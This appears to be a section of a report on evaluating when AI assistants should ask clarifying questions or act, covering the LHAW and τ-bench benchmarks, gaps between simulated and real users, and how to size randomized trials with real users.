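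On long tasks, letting models ask questions can reverse their ranking. *LHAW* removes details from long tasks and runs them with and without a tool for asking questions. On its software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass@3 of 79% without the tool and gained nothing from it, while GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%. *LHAW* also reports the gain per question. On a set of office tasks, this was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, which asked in only 18% of trials. Gain per question favours a model that asks one very useful question and guesses the rest, so the total gain should be reported too.

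The τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") benchmarks come from Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. In the 2024 original, a simulated customer asks for something like a refund or a different flight, and the agent has to get the details, follow the company's rules and leave the database in the right state. In the 2025 version, τ²-bench, the customer can also act, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, so the agent may have to guide them through a repair. The 2026 version adds voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents.

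According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the best model at launch solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when it was given the right documents. Finding and applying the rules is evidently a large part of the difficulty. Qwen3.8 Max now has the best score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score on the voice tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models.

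These scores cover only the outcome, so an agent that asks five needless questions and then issues the right refund gets a full score. To test a clarify-or-act policy with τ-bench, researchers would also have to count the agent's questions and measure how long it takes. Sierra found that some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy on the banking tasks.

### Simulated users

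Nearly all of these tests use a language model or a lookup tool in place of the user, because paying people to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. In the original sharded experiment, the simulator seldom made an error that hurt the assistant. But the simulated users always knew the answer and never changed their minds, so they could still be a poor guide to how real people behave.

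In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Simulated customers were politer than people and gave more details at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent did worse with four small models trained to imitate people than with real customers, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models could not follow their role.

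Simulators therefore tend to make agents look better than they are. Their effect on the choice between asking and acting is harder to predict. A simulated user who volunteers every detail leaves less to clarify, which favours acting at once. But one who answers every question fully makes questions look more useful than they would be with a manager who replies "whatever you think".

A test in which simulated users correct every wrong guess probably overstates how safe it is to act first. In the planning tasks, Zhou compared simulated users with 19 people over 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated users' replies. The sample of people is small, but the difference is large and fits the earlier evidence that people often miss errors.

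Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the bias varies with task difficulty. They picked 18 shop tasks, ranging from those GPT-4o never solved in five attempts with a simulated customer to those it always solved, so that its success rate in simulation averaged 50%. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. GPT-4o succeeded with 39.0% of people on the tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation, and with 30.8% on those it had never solved. Seshadri and colleagues take the 30.8% as a sign that simulators underrate agents on hard tasks. Some of that increase comes from selection, though, because GPT-4o may have failed all five attempts at a task partly through bad luck, and a success rate of zero can only go up.

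The same agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer, ranging from 67.0% to 75.9% on all 115 shop tasks. Simulators represent some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

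Asking a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For a clarify-or-act policy, this check should cover how asking ranks against acting, as well as how the models rank. A developer could also vary the simulator so that it sometimes doesn't know the answer, ignores the question or changes its mind.

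### A trial with real users

Even people in a study don't need the result of the task for themselves, and they stay because they are paid. In a live product, a developer can randomly assign users to an assistant that asks more questions or one that asks fewer. Random assignment deals with the main weakness of chat logs, in which harder tasks lead to both more questions and more trouble.

Such a trial can need a lot of people, because two policies will treat most requests identically. Suppose they differ on one request in ten, and asking raises success on those from 60% to 80%. Overall success then rises by just 2 points, say from 80% to 82%. A common rule of thumb for the number of requests needed in each group is

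n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the average success rate and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives about 6,200 requests per group.

Randomising at the moment of choice is more efficient. Each time the assistant is about to ask, the software randomly picks whether it asks or states its assumption and carries on. The difference to detect is then 20 points, for which the formula gives 84 requests per group. Only one request in ten qualifies, so the test needs about 1,700 requests in all. Testing for missed questions would also require the software to make the assistant ask occasionally when it would have acted.

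This method can't show how people adapt to a policy. A manager whose assistant always asks may stop mentioning the period, while one whose assistant guesses may learn to write fuller requests. Measuring these changes takes a longer trial in which each person's assistant keeps the same policy for weeks.

User satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure in a live product, but it could lead a developer to the wrong policy. In the experiment on everyday decisions, answering questions made people feel better understood but also made them less likely to catch errors. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people's approval of the assistant's usual messages did not predict success.

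Automatic scores have problems too. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful. Of the conversations it had marked as successes, people judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what people care about. That is partly right, since some τ-bench tasks had faulty answer keys and the score can't detect a correct refusal. But some of the people may have overlooked a mistake.

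A trial should therefore record satisfaction and success separately. For the sales summaries, someone could check a random sample against the company's records and ask each manager a week later which period the board had needed and whether she had to redo the work. The sample should include managers who left without replying to the assistant's questions. Otherwise, an assistant that drives people away with questions would be judged only by those who answered them.

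An assistant should be consistent about whether it checks before doing something irreversible, such as emailing the board. Developers can test this with a simulated mailbox.
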